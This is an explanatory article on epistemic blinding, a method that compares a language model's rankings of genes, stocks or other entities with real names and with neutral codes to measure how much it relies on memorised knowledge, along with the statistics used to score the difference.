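# Epistemic blinding: hiding names to measure how far a language model relies on memory rather than supplied data

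## Why one answer cannot show where it came from

Epistemic blinding measures how much the names in a language model's prompt affect its answer. When an analyst wants a model to rank genes, companies or job applicants from a table of data, they run the same prompt twice, once with the real names and once with neutral codes such as Gene_088. They then compare the results.

The method grew out of a search for drug targets, the genes or proteins on which a medicine might act. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, gave Anthropic's language model Claude a table of 100 genes for colorectal cancer and asked it to pick and rank the 20 best targets using only the features in the table. Each gene had seven numbers, including how often tumours carry a mutation in it. Claude ranked the gene KRAS first and cited its "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", meaning that drugs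 against the gene's protein already exist. This is true, but none of the seven numbers concerns existing drugs. Claude learned it from its training text. When a code replaced the gene's name, Claude ranked the same gene fifth.

In this case, the wording showed that the model had drawn on its training, but often there would be no such sign. KRAS also had a very high mutation frequency, so a ranking based only on the data would put it near the top too. A justification that cited only that frequency would have been consistent with either source. The justification is also text generated by the same model, so it can offer clues about how the model produced the ranking but is not a reliable record of the process. Cuccarese concludes that a single output cannot show how much came from the data and how much from training.

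### Two sources, one answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs huge amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts each next token, a word or part of a word. Predicting text about KRAS or Apple well requires facts about them, so training leaves many such facts in the weights. What a model learns this way is called its *parametric memory*. This memory doesn't cover events after the *knowledge cutoff*, the date when the training data ends.

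The prompt is the text a user gives to the trained model. In a ranking task, it contains an instruction and some evidence, the *supplied data*, about each *entity* (the gene, company, drug or person being ranked). The weights stay fixed while the model answers. To produce each token, the model combines the prompt and the weights in a single calculation that gives probabilities for what comes next. Nothing in the resulting token shows how much the prompt and the weights each contributed. An instruction to use only the supplied data is also part of the prompt, and the model still uses its weights when it answers.

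The model needs parametric memory, which is what it learned in training, to read the column headings or relate a mutation to a disease. The concern is only with what it has learned about particular entities.

### How a name triggers stored facts

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced part of how a language model gets from a name to a stored fact. They studied two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". These models process text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token. In the early layers, the vector at the last token of the name comes to encode many attributes of the named thing. Information about the relation, here ownership, then moves to the end of the sentence. In the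 upper layers, components called attention heads use that information to extract the matching attribute from the name's vector. When the researchers converted GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" back into words at layer 40 of 48, the top-scoring words included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark.

These models process each token using only the text up to that point, so a name at the start of a sentence picks up its associations regardless of what follows. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan. Once the network has combined the two words into one internal feature, the weights attached to that feature automatically add facts such as "Chicago Bulls player".

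In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to blinding, but inside the model. They looked for single neurons that respond to one entity across many prompts. They found candidate neurons for 200 well-known entities, 99% of them in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. They then replaced the name with the letter X in 109 questions that the model could answer. When they put the internal vector of an average entity at that position, a correct answer appeared among the model's five most likely continuations in 1.8% of cases. Activating the missing entity's neuron raised the figure to 63.3%, while activating another entity's neuron left it at 1.8%.

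The 63.3% is probably somewhat high, because the researchers picked the best activation strength for each entity separately. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in the six other models they examined. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the same neurons mostly responded to misspellings, acronyms and foreign forms of the tested names, which suggests that abbreviating a name is a poor way to hide it.

Recognising a name can also change an answer without supplying any correct fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that push the model to decline questions by default. Other features, active for familiar names, suppress these. The model declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person, but when the researchers activated the familiar-name features, it named one seemingly at random. Without any such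 intervention, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper by other people. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the refusal, even though the model did not give a correct answer.

Evidence from training also supports this. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on text in which most names had been anonymised. They answered factual questions at close to chance, even though 10–13% of the mentions had not been anonymised. Models thus seem to link most facts about an entity to its name, but a description can also identify the entity. The paper's example is a sentence about the 44th president of the world's most powerful country, which describes Barack Obama.

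In most of these experiments, the researchers asked the model only to recall a fact. In a ranking task, the model can use both remembered facts and supplied data, and studies of recall do not establish how much weight it gives to each.

### Why uneven fame matters

A language model's memory can add more about some genes than others because the literature covers human genes very unevenly. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) report in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* that 5% of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. The pattern is also old, as the 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 made up 49% of the literature of 2015. Importance explains part of this. The most-studied genes are three to five times more likely to show signs of biological importance, such as sensitivity to damaging mutations, but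 they receive 13 times the attention of the least-studied.

Researchers favoured familiar genes in their papers long before anyone trained a language model on those papers, even when their experiments had found changes in many others. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies that measured the activity of many genes at once. Together these studies found changes in 18,295 genes, but their titles and abstracts mentioned only 161, which were already far better studied than the rest.

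How often a name appears in the training text influences a model's judgements. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested this directly with OLMo, a family of models whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) and had the models judge which of two entities was more popular. The larger model's popularity ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The sample inflates that figure because it includes only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type. The correlation was 0.31 among the rare entities alone and 0.51 among the common ones.

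Genes show a similar pattern. Huang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-Gene*, tested 27 models and found that they were much more accurate on well-studied genes than on provisional entries whose symbols begin with "LOC". They point out that the names may contribute, because an established gene name, unlike a serial number, often hints at what the gene does. In *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to rank genes higher when they had more submissions to ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and their links to disease.

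A famous gene can also rank high because of its data. Stoeger and colleagues predicted how many publications a gene has from its physical and biological properties alone, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual numbers. One of the useful properties was sensitivity to loss-of-function mutations, and Cuccarese's table has a column for almost the same thing. A model that used only the table would therefore still favour some famous genes. Counting the famous names in one ranking cannot show whether the model relied on memory or on the table. That requires having the model rank the same rows without the names.

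### The analogy with blinding in science

Cuccarese says the method applies the principle behind blinding in clinical trials. Patients in a blinded trial do not know whether they get the drug or a placebo, and in a double-blind trial the clinicians do not know either, so their expectations cannot influence the outcome.

Physicists use a related practice called blind analysis, in which researchers analyze their data without seeing the result. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* recounts an early case, Dunnington's measurement of the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The answer depended on an angle in the apparatus that Dunnington measured accurately only when the analysis was complete and ready to publish. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), a psychologist and a Nobel-winning physicist, argued in *Nature* for wider use of such methods. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that a computer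 displays the results with random noise, a systematic bias or scrambled labels, so investigators make their analytic decisions before they know which hypothesis those decisions will help.

Scrambling labels is the practice most similar to replacing gene names with codes such as Gene_088. Both withhold information that could prejudice a judgement, and both must preserve the features an appropriate analysis needs, which MacCoun and Perlmutter list among the challenges of blinding. The supernova study *Measurement of Ωm, ΩΛ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae* was therefore designed to hide as little as possible while still countering bias.

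The analogy with a randomised trial is weakest on whether the blinding holds. In a trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so a patient's earlier records cannot reveal the assignment. But the numbers in a gene's row describe that gene, and a distinctive row can identify it almost as well as its name. *Re-identification* is when a model works out a hidden entity from the remaining data. Cuccarese acknowledges that a 42% mutation frequency in colorectal cancer "effectively identifies KRAS", yet that figure remained in the blinded row.

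Human analysts can also see through a blind. *Blinding multi-probe cosmological experiments* (2019) warns that if blinding only shifts the values in a readable results file, the true results are easy to uncover and analysts may be tempted to peek. It recommends altering the data at an earlier stage. A physicist can still decide not to peek, but in a language model, recognition may be part of the same calculation that produces the ranking, with no separate step at which anyone could forbid it.

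The two practices also differ in purpose. Physicists use blind analysis to get a less biased result, which they report after lifting the blind. Cuccarese does not claim that the blinded ranking is better, because drugs against KRAS do exist and that fact is relevant. The analyst keeps both rankings and uses the difference between them as the measurement.

### Origin and terms

Cuccarese named epistemic blinding in April 2026, but researchers were already hiding entity names from language models. Cuccarese cites work from 2023 in which Wang and colleagues altered entity names to counter bias in factual question answering, and finance researchers had also masked company names. In an earlier study that Cuccarese discusses, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what sets of genes do and had human experts judge the answers blind, but the prompts contained the real gene names.

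The *blinded prompt* uses codes in place of names, and the *unblinded prompt* uses the real names. The *name effect* is the difference between their results, whether it comes from parametric memory or something else. Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, so two runs of an identical prompt can also differ. The size of that difference is the *noise floor*. A name effect no larger than the noise floor is not evidence that the name mattered.

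Other errors bias the name effect as a measure of memory. Re-identification tends to make it too small, because memory then shapes the blinded answer too. *Information loss*, which occurs when hiding a name also removes useful meaning, can make it too large. For example, the ending "-mab" marks a drug as a monoclonal antibody, and replacing the name with a code removes that clue even if the model has learned nothing about the particular drug.

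Two checks help distinguish these possibilities. A *recall probe* is a separate question that tests whether the model can already produce the recorded answer without being given any evidence. A *positive control* is a test case with a known effect. If the comparison misses that effect, two matching lists are weak evidence that the model ignored the names.

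## The procedure, step by step

Cuccarese describes the protocol as little more than text replacement. The difficulty is in making sure that the two prompts differ only in the names. There are six steps:

1. Find the columns that identify the entities.
2. Build one mapping from names to codes and use it in every table.
3. Look for other features that could reveal an entity's identity.
4. Shuffle the rows and write them out as text.
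5. Run the blinded and unblinded prompts in separate, fresh sessions.
6. Translate the codes in the blinded answer back into names.

### A five-row example

Suppose an analyst wants to rank five genes as drug targets for colorectal cancer. With made-up values, the unblinded prompt might contain this table:

| Gene | Tumours with a mutation (%) | Activity in tumour vs. normal tissue | Growth lost when gene is switched off (%) |
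|---|---|---|---|
| RNF43 | 8 | 1.1× | 12 |
| EGFR | 3 | 1.4× | 25 |
| TNIK | 6 | 2.3× | 61 |
| KRAS | 31 | 1.2× | 58 |
| CDK8 | 4 | 2.6× | 44 |

A script assigns the codes at random: RNF43 becomes Gene_02, EGFR becomes Gene_05, TNIK becomes Gene_01, KRAS becomes Gene_04 and CDK8 becomes Gene_03. The blinded prompt has the same rows in the same order:

| Gene | Tumours with a mutation (%) | Activity in tumour vs. normal tissue | Growth lost when gene is switched off (%) |
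|---|---|---|---|
| Gene_02 | 8 | 1.1× | 12 |
| Gene_05 | 3 | 1.4× | 25 |
| Gene_01 | 6 | 2.3× | 61 |
| Gene_04 | 31 | 1.2× | 58 |
| Gene_03 | 4 | 2.6× | 44 |

Both prompts begin with the same instruction: "Rank these five genes from best to worst as drug targets for colorectal cancer. Use only the values in the table, and give a reason for each position."

Suppose the blinded answer is Gene_04, Gene_01, Gene_03, Gene_05, Gene_02, which the mapping translates to KRAS, TNIK, CDK8, EGFR, RNF43. If the unblinded answer is KRAS, EGFR, TNIK, CDK8, RNF43, then EGFR ranks second with the names visible and fourth with them hidden. Doctors already treat colorectal cancer with drugs against EGFR, so memory is a plausible explanation for the difference. But with only one run of each prompt, the analyst can't yet tell whether the difference exceeds the noise floor.

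### Finding every identifier

Names often appear outside the name column. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested AI agents, which are models that write and run their own code, on questions about gene activity in individual cells. In ten of these tasks, they hid the gene names by replacing them in every data file, the question, the answer options and the background text. They deleted the column of Ensembl identifiers, which are serial numbers for genes in a public database, because these map directly to the names. They also had to change cell labels such as "CD14+ monocytes", since CD14 is a gene. If an analyst overlooks one of these places, some names remain in the blinded prompt, and the measured name effect will tend to be too small.

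Blinding can also replace too much. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to hide sensitive details in benchmark questions. One question gave the price of a euro as $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and asked which statement about the currencies was true. The tool replaced both prices with codes. The model had answered correctly when it could see the prices, but with the codes it concluded that the euro had lost value. The answer changed because the tool had removed the evidence, not because the model had been relying on memory.

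The same tool also missed some sensitive details, finding just over 91% of them in the researchers' evaluations. With a table, an analyst can avoid both errors by listing exactly which columns to replace, but free text needs to be checked by hand.

### One mapping for all the tables

Using the same codes in every table keeps each gene's data together. Suppose the analyst in the example adds a second table on side effects, and a script assigns its codes separately. Gene_04 could then be KRAS in one table and EGFR in the other. The model would combine KRAS's mutation rate with EGFR's side effects, and the blinded ranking would change for a reason unrelated to memory.

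Each entity also needs its own code. Deußer and colleagues compared several ways of hiding names on MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning over long texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 when every entity had a distinct numbered code, 0.58 when the codes gave only a category, such as "city", and 0.52 when a single marker replaced every name. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the scoring scripts require the original names and a shared marker cannot be translated back into them.

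The codes should carry no information either. If a script numbers the genes alphabetically or by an earlier score, the numbers give the model a hint. Zhang and Li avoided this by assigning codes at random.

Studies differ on how long a mapping should last. *GenoMorph* (2026), a study of models that link genomic data to disease, used the same codes throughout its benchmark. *Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026), an audit of biology benchmarks for their dependence on names, used new codes for every question. Up to ten of its questions shared one call to the model, so with permanent codes the model could have used facts about a gene from one question to answer another. Permanent codes don't create this problem if every question has its own session.

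### Preparing the rows

In a test that ranked stocks, Cuccarese rescaled all the features to make re-identification harder, because market value and sector together are enough to identify most of the largest firms. An analyst who rescales features has to do so in both prompts, or the comparison will mix the effect of the names with that of the rescaling.

Shuffling the rows removes information that their order might contain. A table sorted by an earlier score shows the model a ranking before it has made its own, and alphabetical order gives clues to the hidden names. Even an arbitrary order can influence the model's ranking, an effect called position bias. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) measures it by shuffling the same list of candidates in the prompt repeatedly and checking how well the resulting rankings agree. According to *Position Bias Undermines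 Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026), the input order can change which of two items a model prefers.

Using the same shuffled order in both prompts partly controls for a model's bias towards early rows, because the bias can affect both sets of answers. But it may be stronger in the blinded prompt, which gives the model less information. In one set of tasks that Brilli and Georgila examined, the prompt was little more than a name and a list of candidate genes. The model got 74.2% right with names and 8.2% without, compared with 9.3% expected from guessing. The blinded answers were consistent with choosing by position alone. Repeating the whole comparison with several different shuffles shows how much the result depends on the order.

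The two prompts should match exactly except for the names. In their clinical test, Brilli and Georgila kept the numerical evidence byte-for-byte identical, which rules out differences in rounding or layout. A note in the blinded prompt explaining that the names are hidden would be a second difference, and it probably wouldn't help much. Deußer and colleagues tried a short and a long version of such a note, and neither consistently improved GPT-4o mini's scores.

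### Keeping the two sessions apart

In a chat session, the model receives the earlier messages along with each new one. If the analyst runs the unblinded prompt and then the blinded one in the same session, the model can match Gene_04's 31% mutation rate to the row for KRAS and identify the gene without relying on its training. If the blinded prompt comes first, the model could repeat its blinded ranking when it sees the names. Either way, the two answers become more alike and the name effect shrinks. A product that saves memories between sessions can cause the same problem, so opening a new chat window doesn't always prevent it.

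Agents need stricter separation because they can open files and may be able to search the web. Zhang and Li started each run in a new sandbox, an isolated workspace that held only the files for that task. The agents had no web access, saved memories or user settings. Zhang and Li then checked all 2,944 runs (16,091 tool calls) for attempts to reach benchmark answers or anything outside the sandbox, and found none.

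In some tests during development, the researchers swapped data between genes, and one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. A leftover file name could just as easily reveal a hidden gene. To prevent such leaks, they passed every file, including the unaltered originals, through the same program, which standardised the headers and removed precomputed summaries.

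In their main experiment, Brilli and Georgila asked a model whether drug programmes had advanced beyond Phase II clinical trials. They told the model not to use the network but did not block it, and they did not keep the files for different conditions in separate sandboxes. Because of this weaker isolation, they repeated 150 of the 286 cases with fresh agents and complete logs, which showed no web searches or other retrieval. Accuracy was 76.0% with names and 56.0% without, compared with 78.3% and 53.1% in the full experiment. The logs cover only the repeated cases, but the similar results make it less likely that a leak caused the original gap.

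### Translating the codes back

The analyst keeps the mapping out of the blinded session and uses a script to replace the codes with names once the ranking is final. If the model did this itself, it would see the names and could change the ranking. The script must match whole codes, because otherwise replacing Gene_1 would also alter the start of Gene_10. Padding the numbers so that all codes have the same length, as in Gene_088, also prevents this.

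The script should also check that each code in the answer exists and appears only once. When Deußer and colleagues replaced "Europe" with a code in a question about which country has the most Nobel laureates in science, one model answered with a placeholder that was not in the mapping. An analyst who silently drops such entries will end up comparing lists of different lengths.

### The released software

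Cuccarese released the protocol as an open-source tool with configuration templates, worked examples and comparison scripts. The user supplies the data and a settings file in YAML, a simple text format, and the tool produces the matched prompts. After the model has answered both, the tool measures how much the two rankings overlap and how far the entities moved.

The procedure is also available as a "skill" for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A skill is a package of instructions that the agent loads when relevant, in this case when a user asks it to rank, score or prioritise named entities. From a single request, the agent reads the data, identifies the entity columns, writes the configuration file, produces both prompts and runs the comparison. Cuccarese reasons that analysts won't stop to replace the names in their data with codes and run a parallel session unless it takes almost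 no effort.

An agent that has read the original table has seen the names, so it should pass the blinded prompt to a fresh session rather than rank the genes itself. The agent also decides which columns count as identifiers, and any it overlooks will stay visible. A user can catch such omissions by reading the configuration file before relying on the result.

### Blinding earlier in the pipeline

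Fame can also affect the numbers. If a column counts the papers that link each gene to a disease, it will favour well-studied genes even when the analyst hides their names. The comparison can't detect this bias because both prompts contain the same column. For the cancer rankings, Cuccarese therefore left out gene–disease links extracted from the literature, along with other sources that would mostly reflect uneven research attention.

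Cuccarese also used blinding earlier, when creating the formula that scores the genes. A language model wrote candidate scoring functions using features identified only by their position in a list. It might propose doubling feature 0 and adding feature 3, for instance, with nothing to indicate that feature 3 was mutation frequency. The functions took only numbers as input, so the model received no gene names.

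The model improved these functions by a process similar to evolution. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open-source system of this kind. The system keeps an archive of programs and their scores, and selects a parent program from it, usually favouring those that score well. A language model edits the parent's code, rewrites it or combines it with another program. The system runs the new program, scores it and stores the result for later rounds.

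Cuccarese's search produced 53 candidate functions over 13 generations, and the resulting function placed approved drug targets in the top 20 for 10 of 18 diseases. So a model can help build a working scoring function without knowing which genes it will rank. How impressive that figure is depends on how many genes the function had to rank and how many approved targets each disease has. Measuring the effect of names would also require running the same search with the names visible.

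This kind of blinding can leak too. The prompts that Lange and colleagues describe include the parent program's code, its scores and written feedback. A variable called "mutation_frequency" would reveal what a feature means, and feedback listing the badly ranked genes would reveal their names. The user also writes a general message describing the task. In *DrugSAGE* (2026), which used the same system without blinding, this message described the model as an expert in drug discovery and named the task.

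Hiding what the features mean also has a drawback. The model can't apply general knowledge, such as the fact that blocking a gene that healthy cells need is likely to cause side effects, so it has to find useful combinations from the scores alone.

### When to use it

Cuccarese's rule of thumb is to blind a language model whenever you would blind a human analyst doing the same task. More specifically, the method is for cases that meet three conditions:

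- The data contain information that is relevant to the decision. Otherwise the blinded ranking is close to arbitrary, and a large difference between the lists says little about whether the model neglected useful evidence.
- The entities appear unevenly in the training text, as human genes do.
- Someone will act on the answer, which makes the extra run worth the trouble.

Cuccarese advises against blinding when the user wants to draw on what the model learned in training, as in summarising literature, looking up facts or generating hypotheses. A model can't summarise research on KRAS if the prompt identifies the gene only as Gene_04.

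## Scoring the difference between two rankings

After translating the codes back into names, the analyst measures how far apart the two lists are. Several measures are available, and they can give very different impressions of the same lists. To interpret any of them, the analyst also needs to know how much the model's rankings vary between runs when the names stay the same.

### Measures of overlap

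*Top-k overlap* is the number of names that two lists of length k share. In Cuccarese's stock test, the blinded and unblinded top-20 lists shared 13 names on average, or 65%. The count ignores order, so two lists with the same 20 names in opposite orders get a perfect score. It also depends on the cut-off, so a gene that drops from 20th to 21st place lowers the overlap as much as one that drops from 1st to 100th.

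The *Jaccard index* divides the number of shared names by the number of different names in the two lists together. If two lists of length k share m names, they contain 2k − m different names, so

J = m / (2k − m)

Two top-20 lists that share 13 names overlap by 13/20 = 65%, but their Jaccard index is only J = 13/27 = 0.48. When the lists are equally long, the index adds no information to the overlap.

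When two lists differ in length, the Jaccard index reflects that difference as well as any disagreement over names. If all 10 names on one list also appear on a list of 20, the index is only 0.5. For this reason, *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), a study of how language models select genes from a table, also reports the overlap coefficient. This is the number of shared names divided by the length of the shorter list, which is 1 in the same example.

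### Measures of order

*Mean rank shift* is the average number of places an entity moves, ignoring direction:

mean rank shift = (1/n) × Σ |unblinded rank − blinded rank|

In the five-gene example from the previous section, EGFR moved two places, TNIK and CDK8 moved one each, and KRAS and RNF43 did not move. The mean shift is 4/5 = 0.8 places. The mean does not show whether one gene moved far or many moved a little, and 0.8 places is a larger change in a list of five than in a list of 100.

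*Kendall's tau* looks at pairs of entities. As Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) define it in *Can LLMs Rank?*, a pair is concordant if both rankings put the same member first, and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n entities,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The five genes form ten pairs, and only EGFR–TNIK and EGFR–CDK8 changed order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Every pair has the same weight, so a swap between 1st and 2nd place lowers tau as much as a swap between 99th and 100th, though only the first is likely to affect a decision.

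Mean rank shift and τ both require each entity's position in both rankings. If the model returns only a top 20, the analyst can calculate them only for the names that appear in both lists. This leaves out the entities that entered or left the top 20, which are often the ones that moved the most. If 13 names appear in both lists in the same order, τ = 1 even though the other seven were replaced. Asking for a complete ranking or a score for every candidate avoids this problem.

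When a ranking is built from scores, some entities may tie. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) shows that the way ties are handled can substantially change a similarity score. In a blinding test, a program that breaks ties alphabetically will sort by name in one condition and by code in the other, creating a difference that did not come from the model. Breaking ties in both conditions with the same random order of the entities, fixed in advance, avoids this.

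*Rank-biased overlap* gives more weight to the top of the list and works when the lists share only some names. *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) describes it as a weighted average of the agreement at every depth. If A₁ is the share of names in common in the top one, A₂ in the top two, and so on, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The analyst chooses p, between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the top ranks. With p = 0.9, swapping 1st and 2nd place lowers the score by 0.1, while swapping 19th and 20th lowers it by less than 0.001. The analyst should choose p before seeing the results, because the choice is a judgement about which ranks matter.

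The sum also continues past the end of the list. With p = 0.9, the first 20 depths carry 88% of the weight, and programs differ in how they handle the remaining 12%. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of brands and sources in AI search answers, uses the lowest score that the visible lists allow, to avoid guessing about unobserved ranks.

Top-k overlap is the most direct measure for deciding which 20 genes to test in the laboratory. Tau or rank-biased overlap can then show whether the order also changed.

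### The overlap expected by chance

Even two random lists share some names on average. If each list contains k names drawn at random from the same N candidates, each name in the first list has a k/N chance of appearing in the second, so the expected overlap is k²/N. For top-20 lists, that is 4 names from 100 candidates and 0.8 from 500.

The same overlap therefore means different things in different tasks. One correction rescales the overlap so that chance gives 0 and identical lists give 1:

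corrected overlap = (m − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

Corrected for chance, thirteen shared names give a score of 0.56 with 100 candidates and 0.64 with 500. Exceeding chance is easy, though, because both prompts contain the same table, and any two analysts who read it with some care would produce lists with more in common than random ones.

### The noise floor

At the other end of the scale, two runs of the same prompt seldom share all 20 names. The analyst has to measure this noise floor by repeating each condition and comparing the runs with one another. Suppose that several blinded and several unblinded runs give these averages:

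| Runs compared | Shared names in the top 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded with blinded | 18 | 10% |
| Unblinded with unblinded | 18 | 10% |
| Blinded with unblinded | 15 | 25% |

A quarter of the list changed when the names were hidden (last row), but 10 of those 25 percentage points also appear when the names don't change. The remaining 15 points, or three names, are a better estimate of the name effect than the full 25.

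This subtraction has an exact meaning. Let bᵢ be the probability that entity i makes the list in a blinded run, and uᵢ the probability in an unblinded run. Two independent blinded runs share Σbᵢ² names on average, two unblinded runs share Σuᵢ², and one of each shares Σbᵢuᵢ. Averaging the first two and subtracting the third gives

excess = ½ × Σ(uᵢ − bᵢ)²

The excess is zero only if revealing the names leaves every entity's chance of making the list unchanged. An excess of three could come from three genes that always make the list when names are shown and never when they are hidden, plus three that do the opposite. Because the formula squares the differences, small changes add little to the excess. If 20 genes each gain or lose 10 percentage points, the excess is a tenth of a name. Calculating the excess also requires both floors, since blinded runs may vary more or less than unblinded ones.

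Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), of the company Unusual, used this kind of design in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*. They asked models for product recommendations and varied a description of the buyer. The brands recommended to the same kind of buyer had a Jaccard index of 0.42 to 0.51 across repeats, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 between different buyers. Without the first range, a reader would probably have attributed all the disagreement to the buyer's description. The ranges are not fully comparable, because the first comes from sets pooled over five runs and the second from sets pooled over ten.

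### How large the noise is

Resending an identical prompt measures the noise from random token sampling, but not the noise from row order or code assignment.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much rankings differ through sampling alone, using a task much like the one in Cuccarese's *From language-model stock rankings to testable economic rules*. Four OpenAI models each scored 47 to 50 anonymised Chinese stocks five times for each of 72 months, with the same codes and row order each time. The top fifth of the list overlapped by 83% between runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and by 95% between runs of GPT-6 Astra, with the other two models in between. Even Astra's runs had exactly the same top fifth in only 395 of 720 comparisons. An 84% overlap between blinded and unblinded lists from such a task would be consistent with ordinary noise for Luna but would show a clear difference for Astra.

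The overlap between repeated runs of the same prompt varies widely by task. Riasat gave three models a table of gene statistics and found that ten repeats of a prompt for a top 20 produced identical lists. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) sent 117 shopping questions to consumer chatbots three times each. ChatGPT's product lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.178 across repeats, about the same as their overlap with the lists in Google's AI Overviews. Varying product names and live web searches, both of which a supplied table avoids, contributed to the low overlap.

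A model can give the same list every time it receives the same prompt and still give a very different one after a small change in wording. Riasat tried two similar wordings of the request, one emphasising statistical significance and the other effect size. The two top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of 0.74 for ChatGPT, 1.00 for Claude and 0.08 for Gemini. The change of emphasis may justify some of the difference. Replacing names with codes also changes the prompt, so the floor should include differences caused by other changes that ought not to matter.

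Row order is the most obvious of these. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the same passages ten times for five models trained to score search results. The models ranked the passages about equally well, but the sets of passages scoring above a threshold overlapped by only 66% to 84% between shuffles, depending on the model.

Models vary in how much the input order of the candidates affects their rankings. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) measures ranking quality with nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top. Shuffling the candidates changed Gemini Decision 1's score by no more than 0.004 on three datasets. It lowered Perplexity Flash v1.2's score by 0.026 on one dataset and raised it by 0.037 on another.

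The codes themselves seem to have a smaller effect, but there is less evidence. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tests order and labels separately on three models. Reversing the candidates lowered nDCG by up to 0.131. Replacing the sequential labels with unrelated numbers raised nDCG slightly in some cases and lowered it slightly in others. Five identical repeats gave the same scores to four decimal places, so resending the prompt would have put the noise floor at zero. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a test that assigned the same anonymous labels to a table's columns in 24 different ways. The measured value of the real column names varied with the assignment and in some cases appeared to change sign.

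A sound design uses a new row order and a new set of codes for each repeat, but keeps the row order the same in both prompts. Cuccarese ran the stock comparison with five seeds but does not report how much the rankings overlapped between runs of the same condition. The spread across seeds shows how stable the difference was, but not how much of it was noise.

Measuring how stable a model's rankings are takes repeated runs, even if one run contains few contradictions. Pokharel and colleagues had three models compare pairs of people in need of housing or emergency care. Llama's choices contained the fewest contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but Qwen's final rankings were the most stable from run to run.

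### How many repeats

*DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of counting objects in images, uses a simple threshold for comparing single scores such as accuracy. If σ is the standard deviation between repeats, two single runs must differ by about 1.96 × √2 × σ to count as different. The √2 accounts for variation in both runs. Three repeats in each of 18 combinations of model and condition gave a pooled σ of 0.70 points and a threshold of 1.93 points. Estimates for individual combinations ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points, so a threshold measured on one model is a poor guide for another. Three repeats of one combination are also too few for a reliable estimate.

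*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) uses a cruder rule, counting a difference only if it exceeds the range of results within the first condition plus the range within the second. The paper reports one effect that went from +23.3 to −9.3 points when the researchers repeated a supposedly identical test. This method is easy to apply, but ranges grow with the number of repeats, so the rule becomes stricter as the evidence improves.

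### A permutation test

A permutation test makes better use of the repeats. If the names make no difference, it shouldn't matter which prompt produced which list, and shuffling the labels "blinded" and "unblinded" should give an excess about as large as the real one. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) describe such a test for changes to a prompt in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They compare the meaning of texts, but the method accepts any measure of similarity, including top-k overlap. For rankings, it could work like this:

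1. Run each prompt five times and calculate the excess from the ten lists.
2. Divide the ten lists at random into two new groups of five and calculate the excess again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say B = 10,000, and count how often the excess is at least as large as the real one.
4. Calculate p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

A small p means that noise alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The test must shuffle whole lists. Shuffling the overlap scores instead would make it invalid, because each list is used in several comparisons and so the scores are not independent.

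The number of runs limits how small p can get. Three runs of each prompt can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so p can't fall much below 0.1 however large the name effect is. With four runs of each prompt the limit is about 0.03, and with five it is about 0.008. If each blinded run shares its row order with one unblinded run, the analyst should swap labels only within those pairs, and then needs at least six pairs to get p below 0.05.

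A low p-value shows that the labels mattered for this table, but not that the effect is large or would appear with other data. Testing whether it appears with other data requires more tables, not just more runs on the same one.

### Does the shift follow fame?

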